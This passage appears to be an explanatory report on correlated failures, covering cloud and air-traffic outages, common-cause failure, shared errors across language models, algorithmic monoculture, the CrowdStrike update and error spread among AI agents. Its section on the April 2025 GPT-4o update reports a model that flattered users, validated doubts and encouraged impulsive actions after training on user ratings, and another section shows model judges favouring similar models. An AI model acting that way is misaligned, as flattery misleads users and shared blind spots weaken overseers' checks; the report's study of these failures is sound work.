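On the night of 19 October 2025, DynamoDB failed again in northern Virginia, one of AWS's most important regions. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the software that manages the service's entries in DNS, which translates internet names into numerical addresses.

AWS had split this job between two kinds of program. A Planner regularly drew up a plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three Enactors applied the plans, running separately so that the failure of one wouldn't stop the others. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked that it was newer than the one in force.

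That night one Enactor ran into unusual delays. It had made its check at the start, but the result was out of date by the time the Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address. Meanwhile, another Enactor had applied a much newer plan and begun deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one, which the clean-up deleted because of its age. This deletion removed every numerical address for the regional service and left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented all the Enactors from applying another plan, so staff had to repair the records by hand.

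Customers and other AWS services could no longer find DynamoDB, although its machines were working. The collision was possible because AWS ran several Enactors at once for safety. If only one had been running, its slowness would just have delayed the update.

The DynamoDB errors lasted from 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. Pacific time, but EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, did not recover when they ended. EC2's management program keeps a lease on each physical machine and depends on DynamoDB to renew these leases regularly. Many leases had expired by the time the database recovered. The program tried to restore them all, but the work took so long that new leases expired before it could finish, and each expiry added more work to the queue.

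This was a metastable failure, meaning that the loop continued after its trigger was gone. AWS had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting the machines that ran the management program. The restarts emptied the queues, and by 5:28 a.m. the program had restored all the leases.

The restored program then had a backlog of network settings to send out, so some new virtual servers started without a working connection. Automatic health checks on AWS's load balancers failed for servers that were sound, and the balancers took them out of service and put them back, which reduced the capacity available to customers. Engineers switched off the automatic removals at 9:36 a.m. Amazon also limited the launch of new servers during the recovery. The disruption affected Amazon's shopping site and AWS's support operations.

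The event ended at 2:20 p.m., more than fourteen and a half hours after it began. About four-fifths of that time came after DynamoDB had recovered, so a forecast based only on the time needed to correct the DNS record would have missed most of the outage.

### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sends radar data and controllers' radio traffic over a telecommunications network that a contractor, L3Harris, owns and has run since 2002. The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026) reports that the network's old Cisco routers date from 2001 and should have been retired in 2006. L3Harris is converting copper lines to fibre and adding devices from Juniper, a subsidiary of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), that connect older equipment to newer digital systems. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation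 led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that L3Harris had installed 400 of these devices and that 69 were operating.

Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave Congress a preliminary account on 1 December, which WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* quotes. On 21 October, an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install a device at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas. He tried again on 13 November, unaware of a fault in the main fibre line that prevented the device from configuring itself. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through". The device then set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line, and the flood spread across the network.

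The older equipment received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable around 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Radar and radio faltered at 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports, and at several facilities that handle arrivals and departures. The FAA stopped departures as a precaution. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds still worked, and the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely, according to Travel Noire.

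L3Harris then blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where it had replaced a router three weeks earlier. The network stabilized, and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. As a further precaution, the FAA switched off the broadcasting function on about 60 similar devices.

The disruption lasted longer in the airlines' schedules because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights on 13 November, though the FAA said the ground stop did not cause all of them. Over three days the event affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers. The Korea Times describes all 18,000 as cancellations, while The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* refers only to disrupted flights.

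It isn't clear that this was a metastable failure. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has described messages circulating repeatedly, which could be a sustaining loop. But the network recovered once L3Harris cut off the two sites, so the flood may have needed a continuing source. The network logs could show whether traffic kept circulating after the last new message came in.

### The dispute over the cause

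The parties agree that a flood of messages overwhelmed the network. They disagree about why it started and who should have prevented it.

| Party | Cause of the flood | Condition of the new device |
|---|---|---|
| Bedford, FAA | Bad installation and configuration, which exposed a design flaw | Unable to configure itself over a faulty line |
| Duffy, Department of Transportation | L3Harris's error in placing and configuring the device | Sound |
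| L3Harris | Incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre | No separate verdict |
| HPE | No full explanation | Worked as configured, and isn't a router |

L3Harris says it has asked "the router manufacturer" for a software change but has not named the company. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, reports that HPE says it isn't the manufacturer and that Cisco has declined to comment. HPE also said on 1 December that it had received no request for an update, according to Travel Noire.

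These accounts are partly compatible. A misconfigured device can follow its configuration exactly and send messages that older routers handle badly. Bedford told Congress that three elements had to combine at the same moment. The remedy depends on whether a correct installation could also cause a flood. If L3Harris is right about the incompatibility, careful work by technicians won't be enough and the routers need new software, but better configuration and testing may solve the problem if Duffy is right.

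The FAA has taken both possibilities seriously, since it suspended further installations and switched off broadcasting on the other devices. Burke reports that 68 similar devices had caused no trouble. That offered little reassurance, because even if each installation were an independent trial, 68 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of about 4%, and L3Harris expects to make thousands of these conversions.

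Each party also has reasons to favour its own account. Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told reporters fear of lawsuits may explain the differences, according to Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*. Duffy is asking Congress for about $50 billion to modernise air traffic control. His department also oversees the FAA, which was responsible for supervising L3Harris, and he has acknowledged that this supervision should have been better.

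Bedford said a similar outage in November 2009 had led to safeguards for network changes, but he didn't think the safeguards had worked. (Burke dates that outage to 2010.) On 2 December Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and audit the FAA's oversight of it, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. He told senators that L3Harris had not handed over the network logs from 13 November. The company replied that FAA officials had been reading them at its headquarters since 14 November.

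### Did AI cause the outages of November 2026?

In the same week as the ground stop, Microsoft Outlook failed, some JPMorgan Chase customers couldn't use their accounts, and United Airlines briefly delayed departures. Walker (2026) reports in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing. VandeHei and Allen (2026) went further in *Trust, but prepare* and called the disruption the first real wave of unintended consequences from powerful AI.

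None of the organisations mentioned AI when explaining what went wrong. Chase blamed an internal software bug that delayed transactions with other banks. Microsoft cited a months-old bug combined with higher traffic and reduced capacity, and its servers became overloaded during recovery. United cited only a technology problem. VandeHei and Allen themselves attribute the ground stop to work replacing old copper wires, which counts against their broad claim. *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026) reports that officials also saw no sign of a cyberattack on the FAA or of any link with Microsoft's outage.

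Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages had very little in common and were cascading failures of a kind engineers have known about for decades. She said they had nothing to do with AI-written code. Her description fits the public accounts of Microsoft and the FAA well. The public explanations from Chase and United are too brief to test it.

AI could have contributed less directly, because AI models now find security flaws faster than people can repair them, and a hurried repair can break a working system. According to a Washington Sun report cited by VandeHei and Allen, bank executives and National Security Agency officials told lawmakers that rushed patches for such flaws had contributed to some of the outages. These witnesses may have had evidence that the public lacks. But this account of their testimony is second-hand and doesn't identify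 the outages, and a bank may find it less embarrassing to blame a security emergency than an ordinary mistake.

The number of outages was also less unusual than it seemed. Downdetector, a site that collects reports of service problems, received nearly 6 million from the United States in the week ending 16 November, the most in a year. But Walker also reports that there were only three major outages in the previous 30 days, when five is typical. If major outages occur independently at the typical rate, about one week in nine will have three or more. A cluster like this one could therefore happen without a common cause, although chance can't explain why each outage was so large.

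The evidence against AI as the cause is strongest for the ground stop, because the FAA, L3Harris and HPE all describe a problem with network equipment, though they disagree about almost everything else. Microsoft's bug was months old, so it is also hard to blame on a patch rushed out that week. Chase is the most plausible case of the three, because bank executives were among those who reportedly blamed the patches, and a hurried patch could have introduced an internal bug. The bank's change records would show when the bug entered the software and whether it came with a patch for a flaw that AI had found.

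## What happens when many services depend on the same software or model?

If rushed patches for the same security flaw did contribute to several outages in November 2026, those outages would be a common-cause failure, in which components fail for a shared reason rather than by passing errors to one another. Cutting the links between components can stop a cascade, but it doesn't prevent this kind of failure. A shared weakness also undermines the usual protection against faults, which is to keep spare copies or have a second component check the first.

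### The beta factor

Reliability engineers measure this weakness with the beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that affect all copies at once. If each copy fails at a total rate of λ, all of them fail together at a rate of βλ, and each fails separately at a rate of (1 − β)λ.

Suppose the benefits agency runs three checkers over its decisions and each misses 1% of the errors. If they miss errors independently, all three miss the same one with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. If β is 10%, the probability is

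0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. Nearly all of this comes from the first term, which doesn't depend on the number of checkers. Adding a fourth or a tenth checker would therefore make almost no difference, while halving β would halve the risk.

The formula is crude because it assumes a shared cause affects every copy, when in practice it may affect only two out of three. Engineers commonly use values of β between 1% and 10% for duplicated hardware. For identical copies of a program, β is close to 100%, since a systematic fault affects every copy. An agency that wants independent checks therefore needs programs that differ from each other.

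### Programs written independently

In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Without communicating, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs.

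Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as if their failures had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985: some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two programs written separately both fail on a random input with probability

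E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E[θ] is the average failure rate and Var(θ) measures how much the difficulty varies between inputs. The failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose half of all programs fail on the hardest 2% of inputs and no program ever fails on the rest. The average program then fails on 1% of inputs. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.01% of inputs, but these programs fail together on 0.5% (2% × ½ × ½), fifty times as often. Keeping the teams apart can't prevent this, because their programs all face the same hard inputs.

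Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to teams that use different methods. If the methods lead to errors on different inputs, two programs can fail together even less often than if their failures were independent, but such methods are hard to find.

AI coding agents now make it easy to produce many versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's specification to agents that used 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the original entry test. More than half of these 48 programs never failed on a million random inputs, but on 429 inputs at least two of the 48 failed together, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

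Many of the programs that failed contained the same geometry error. Part of the specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. These programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. The error appeared in all three languages and in programs written by agents from several companies.

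Ron and colleagues then tried majority voting in every group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they present as strong evidence that the method is useful. But one bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Without it, the average would be about 173. Voting works well against a program like that, but a longer entry test would too. Voting gave no protection when two members of a group shared the geometric mistake, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

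*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of tasks, with twelve models and 224 programming problems. On average, a single program was fully correct 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five raised this to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

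### Different models, same mistakes

Buying models from different companies may lower β less than an agency hopes, because the models can still make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

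Random choice is a low standard, though, because exam questions often include a tempting wrong answer that two people who have never met may both choose. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. The 60% still shows that agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it seems, but it doesn't show that the models have copied one another.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher rate of agreement. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 75% of the time would be right about 98% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there is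 no way to tell which one from a vote.

The same problem affects forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Surprising events make some correlation unavoidable for both models and people.

A standard formula shows how much independent evidence a panel provides. If n judges have errors with an average correlation ρ, they are worth

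n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten language models, used to judge which of two answers was better, were worth about 3.5 independent judges. This corresponds to a ρ of about 0.2. At that level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.2 = 5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families were worth between 2 and 2.5. That study used language questions on which people themselves often disagree, so its result may be worse than an agency would see on clear-cut cases.

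A panel of models can still be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between models could identify correct answers better than models trained to grade each step of a solution. All four models shared a genuine error on only 4 of 198 science questions. In one of these, they gave the energy of a reaction per mole instead of per gram, as the answer key required. This 2% error rate might be acceptable for many purposes, but it is well above the 0.16% expected if each model were wrong 20% of the time and they erred independently. Most of the panel's errors would then come from weaknesses the models have in common, which adding similar models would not remove.

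### One model checking another

Agencies that can't afford to have people review every decision may use a second model instead. Without an answer key, a model marks an answer by comparing it with its own, so it approves any mistake it shares. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from the same company as the judge.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are after allowing for their accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree often, even if they have nothing else in common. The measure is

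κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would show. A κ of 0 means that they agree no more than that, and a κ of 1 means complete agreement.

Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. Across all nine judges, the link between similarity and score remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Most of the models in these studies are now old, but the papers from 2026 show that shared errors persist.

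Suppose the benefits agency's model wrongly decides 10,000 of the month's million cases. A checker that misses 10% of errors at random would let 1,000 through. If the checker misreads the law in the same way as the first model in half of those 10,000 cases, it would let at least 5,000 through. Staff would also have less reason to look at them, because two models had agreed. Before relying on a checker, the agency should therefore measure how often it catches that particular model's errors, because the checker's general accuracy doesn't measure this.

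### A better algorithm can make decisions worse

Organisations that make separate decisions about the same people may also share a model. When many decision-makers rely on the same or nearly the same algorithm, they form a monoculture. The usual worry is that a rare shock could make them all fail together. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

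In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings, every pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.5 for the human evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm, a human puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of the person a firm hires is then:

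| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each of the two firms gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both use it, each gets 6.18 on average, less than the 6.21 they would get if both used their own evaluators. When the shared list wrongly ranks a weak candidate near the top, the second firm repeats the mistake. A separate evaluation gives it a chance to notice a good candidate whom the first firm missed.

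Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen at any level of human accuracy, as long as the rankings meet two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second choice. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

The theorem shows that there is always some better algorithm that makes the firms collectively worse off, but not that most better algorithms do. In the example, the loss is only about 0.5%, and an algorithm with perfect accuracy would clearly beat two fallible humans. The result is a reason to doubt that a vendor's accuracy figures are enough to decide whether everyone should use its product, but it isn't evidence of large losses in practice.

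### Refused by everyone

Monoculture may matter more to the people who are subject to the decisions. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, define a ratio that measures how often the same people fail everywhere:

outcome homogenisation = observed share of people who fail everywhere / share expected if failures were independent

The expected share is the product of the individual failure rates. If two lenders each reject 10% of applicants independently, 1% of people are unable to borrow from either. If the lenders use identical models, that share is 10%, and the ratio is 10. For 1,000 people who apply to both:

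| | Independent lenders | Identical lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by both | 10 | 100 |
| Rejected by one | 180 | 0 |
| Rejected by neither | 810 | 900 |
| Total rejections | 200 | 200 |

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing components raises this ratio. Models trained on the same data failed the same individuals more consistently on three datasets that researchers use to study fairness. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it. Adding a simple layer on top of the shared model led to more uniform failures than retraining the whole model. So two agencies that license the same language model don't necessarily refuse the same people.

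Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with 20 language models and real CVs. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If the firms chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none, because all the firms would interview the same people. Using different models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview, even though the models' errors were correlated. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

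### The case for monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that most of this concern is misplaced. Raghavan also co-developed the hiring theorem. Their central argument is that when the number of jobs is fixed, sharing an algorithm doesn't change how many people go without one. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will miss out either way. A firm that loses its favourite candidate moves down its list, so rejection by one firm doesn't imply rejection by the next.

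This also applies to the lenders if they have a fixed amount of money to lend and each person takes one loan. Independent lenders would make 990 loans and identical lenders only 900, so the identical lenders would have money left over, which they could lend to weaker applicants. The table shows more people shut out because it holds the rejection rate at 10%, which implies that fewer loans are available.

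Critics of monoculture might reply that one biased algorithm could exclude a whole ethnic group, whereas 90 different algorithms are unlikely to share the same bias. Hedden and Raghavan point out that people can go without a job even if no algorithm ranks them last. If each firm hires only its top choice and every firm has a different one, someone ranked second by all of them gets no job. Either system could be more likely to exclude a group, depending on what one assumes about the algorithms. A single algorithm may also be easier to audit.

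They also don't accept that a shared algorithm must reject the same people year after year, since a decent one would respond to new qualifications and experience. Separate algorithms can reject the same people just as persistently. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each firm hires its first choice, so A and C get jobs. If both rankings reverse the following year, the firms hire A and C again, and B still has no job.

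They also question whether an equal chance matters when candidates differ in merit, and whether getting past an automated screen is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job. Successful candidates may even benefit from monoculture, because when all firms want the same people, those people can choose among several offers. Kim and colleagues found this effect in their simulations.

The totals in the lenders' table also support the defence. Each person receives 0.2 rejections on average in both cases. Using identical models concentrates the same number of rejections on fewer people, so 90 more applicants avoid rejection altogether.

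Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms have an advantage in gathering information. If one shared system underrates a good candidate early on, nobody may hire that person and discover the mistake. With several systems, it is more likely that some employer will. In their simulations, separate algorithms beat a single algorithm of the same quality, but a single algorithm that combined all the separate algorithms' information usually did as well or better. They acknowledge that building such an algorithm may be impractical. The evidence on language models also shows that combining systems helps less when they share mistakes.

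Hedden and Raghavan's argument works well for jobs, but welfare benefits are different. An agency has no fixed number of disability payments to hand out, so when it wrongly refuses one eligible person, it doesn't offer the money to the next person on a list. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that a monoculture probably would exclude more people where nothing limits how many can succeed. If housing, food and health programmes all used the same faulty software to verify income, the same people could lose all three.

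The average number of refusals would not change, but it is the wrong measure if losing all sources of support at once does more harm than the separate losses combined. A family that loses food assistance can sometimes cut back elsewhere to pay for groceries, but not if it has also lost housing support. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, judge the severity of a decision point by how many people and opportunities it affects and how strictly it controls access. By that standard, shared software for benefits is a greater concern than shared software for one kind of job.

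### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A supplier can also introduce a defect into all copies of its software with a single update. CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon, which monitors computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent a new configuration file to Windows machines around the world. Machines that loaded it crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted.

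CrowdStrike explained the fault in a root-cause analysis the following month. The new file called for 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value in the last position, so the mismatch had caused no trouble. The July file required a particular value there, so Falcon tried to read memory it should not have accessed. Because Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer.

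The company used software to check such files before release, but that software was also built on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values, so it approved the file. Some customers had set Falcon to run older versions to avoid untested changes, but that setting did not cover this kind of file.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. These included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks, since large organisations were the main buyers of Falcon. Withdrawing the file didn't repair machines that could no longer start, so staff had to fix many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

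The airlines and hospitals failed within the same hour because they had all installed the same product, CrowdStrike's Falcon, not because one organization's failure caused another's. A backup computer running Falcon could fail as well. Sending the file to a small group of machines first would have exposed the fault, and CrowdStrike later adopted such staged releases.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

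An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, spread an error that came from a wrong target rather than a malfunction. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

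OpenAI trains its models partly by having them produce answers, scoring the answers with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI concluded that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

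The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the users who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it. But a model that has learned to please users will tend to do well in a trial that measures whether they like it. None of the tests before release specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good, a decision it later called wrong.

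OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the flattery, and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was much easier than CrowdStrike's repair because the model ran on servers that OpenAI controlled. But OpenAI couldn't undo what people had already done on the model's advice, and nobody knows how many people that was. Airlines knew at once that their computers had crashed, but a user who received bad advice along with a compliment might have given the response a thumbs-up.

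## How do errors pass from one AI agent to the next?

AI agents that work together read each other's output, so one agent can start from another's mistake, whereas the flattering version of GPT-4o reached each user separately. Each agent works from its context, which is the text of its instructions, any documents it has retrieved, and messages from other agents. A false figure in a message looks just like a true one, so the agent builds on it, rewords the result and sends that on, often without the document that would expose the mistake.

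*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical test of whether an error has passed from one agent to another. An agent has adopted a false claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion depends on it. Suppose the benefits agency's intake agent wrongly records that a claimant has a second job. If the eligibility agent then writes "refuse, income over the limit", it has adopted the claim without mentioning the job, so a search for "second job" would miss this. An agent that mentions the job only to reject the claim has not adopted it.

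### One false number in four steps

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that the evidence doesn't support. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar planted 346 hallucinations in a chain of four agents that analyse company finances. They describe four states that an error goes through as each agent reworks the previous agent's output. In the invented example below, a company's sales rose from $500 million to $520 million, but the first agent reports $620 million. The last column gives the measured share of errors that escaped detection at the handoff to the next state.

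| State of the error | What the agent writes | Errors that escape at the next handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Raw fact | Sales were $620 million | 24.6% |
| Derived | Sales grew by 24% | 48.3% |
| Narrative | Demand is surging | 89.3% |
| Invisible | The company can safely borrow more | |

A checker can compare the first statement with a single line in the company's accounts. To check the growth rate, it has to find two figures and repeat the calculation, which gives 4%. It can't tell from "Demand is surging" which calculation the claim rests on, and the advice about borrowing contains no number. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the planted errors at the first step but only 50.9% at the fourth. The strongest model in the study detected 87.0% at the first step, and Singh and Pawar project that it would detect about 60–65% at the fourth.

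If the three escape rates described separate, independent checks, an error would get past all of them 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6% of the time, but 23.7% of the errors reached the final output undetected. The same errors may tend to escape every check. If each rate covers all the planted errors, at most 24.6% could escape all three checks. The actual figure is close to that limit, so almost every error that got past the first handoff would also have got past the others.

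The timing of checks matters. When Singh and Pawar checked the text at every handoff, 16.2% of errors survived, compared with 58.4% when they used the same tools only at the end. The final check was just 2.3 percentage points better than no check. These results come from a chain in which every agent changes the form of the information. A chain whose agents also passed on the original figure and its source might lose much less.

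### How an error spreads through a group

Agents don't always work in a line. They may all read a shared conversation, or report to a coordinator, and an error can then come back to an agent that has already dealt with it. Xie and colleagues model this with an equation borrowed from the study of contagion. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted a particular false claim by round t. Then

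s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − Π_j (1 − β s_j(t))]

where the product Π_j covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The number β is the chance that an agent which has adopted the claim passes it to a given reader in one round. (It has nothing to do with the beta factor for common-cause failures.) The number δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in one round, whether because it corrects itself or because the claim falls out of its context.

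The first half of the equation covers agents that already had the claim and kept it, and the second half covers agents that didn't have it. Each message fails to pass the claim on with probability 1 − β s_j(t), so the product is the chance that all of them fail, and the square brackets contain the chance that at least one succeeds.

While the claim is still rare, the equation simplifies. Each round multiplies the number of agents with the claim by about

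1 − δ + βρ(A)

so a small error grows if βρ(A) > δ. Here A is a table of who reads whom, with a row and a column for each agent and a 1 wherever the row's agent reads the column's agent. Its largest eigenvalue, ρ(A), is the factor by which the number of routes open to an error grows with each round of messages. In a group of five who all read each other, every agent has four readers, so ρ is 4. If the same five communicate only through one of them, a coordinator, ρ is 2. An error has four routes out from the coordinator but only one back from each worker, so the number of routes quadruples every two rounds.

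For five agents who all read each other, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. That makes βρ = 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, about 59 times δ. If one agent starts with the claim, the full equation gives these results:

| Round | Expected number of agents with the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4.6 |

The number levels off just below 4.9. Better recovery alone could not prevent the initial growth, because δ can't be more than 1 and βρ is 1.48. If recovery stayed the same, the chance of passing the claim on would have to fall from 37% to about 0.6% to prevent that growth.

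These estimates need caution because they come from tests with a random, meaningless codeword rather than false claims. Xie and colleagues gave the codeword to one agent and counted another agent as affected once its output contained the same word. An agent has no reason to reject a meaningless word, so β here measures how readily agents repeat text. Agents might be more likely to reject a false statement about a claimant's income. The equation also matched the observed curves closely, but it had two adjustable numbers and each curve had only four points.

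### Why the criterion fails for a one-way chain

In a one-way chain, each agent writes only to the next. No message comes back, so every route ends at the last agent and ρ is 0. The criterion for growth then becomes 0 > δ, which is impossible, so it predicts that a small error won't grow.

But the codeword also spread down the chain. For a chain of five agents, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.92 and δ at 0.005, and 92% of the agents had the codeword by the end. With β at 0.92, the codeword would reach the fifth agent 0.92⁴ = 72% of the time even if it had only one chance to pass at each handoff.

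The criterion describes what happens in the long run. A chain can't sustain an error forever, because each agent eventually drops the claim and nothing reintroduces it. But at a recovery rate of 0.5% a round, an agent takes 200 rounds on average to drop it, and this chain ran for only five. A benefits agency that sends each application from intake to eligibility to payment also works mainly in one direction, so a ρ of 0 would give it false reassurance. The chance that an error survives every handoff is more informative there. Xie and colleagues describe the criterion as a heuristic and warn against treating it as a calibrated forecast of risk.

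### Errors in working groups

The same researchers tested groups of three or four agents in six widely used software frameworks. They placed a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions, so that each group began with the same error. Every agent adopted the error in five of the frameworks, and 89.2% did in the sixth. Several groups included an agent whose job was to review the others' work, but this did not reliably stop the error from spreading.

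In groups with a coordinator, errors spread much further when they started with the coordinator than when they started with a worker. In two frameworks, an error that started with the coordinator reached every agent. When it started with a worker, the average share of agents affected was 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. Workers read the coordinator's messages but not each other's, so the coordinator can stop a worker's error, but no other agent is in a position to stop the coordinator's.

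Xie and colleagues also argue that errors are harder to correct late, because later work comes to depend on them. When they intervened at the second step, the group had produced the equivalent of 1.0 round of affected work, compared with 3.9 rounds when they intervened at the sixth. But this measure counts the work produced before the correction, so it would rise with any delay. The increase means there is more work to repair, but it isn't evidence that agents resist the repair.

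Plainly stated false claims spread much less often when they arrived in an ordinary message. They reached the final result close to 0% of the time in most combinations of framework and task, and the highest rate was 46.7%, for a chain of agents working on multi-step mathematics problems. The two experiments count different things and introduce the error at different points. Part of the gap may also exist because an agent normally has to follow its instructions but can check a message against the task. A false premise in a standing instruction is therefore a greater worry for an agency than a false claim in a single message.

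### What does "17 times more errors" mean?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which compared single agents with four kinds of group on web research, financial analysis, planning, office work, programming and computer administration. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement of agents. Every arrangement had the same tools and a similar amount of computing.

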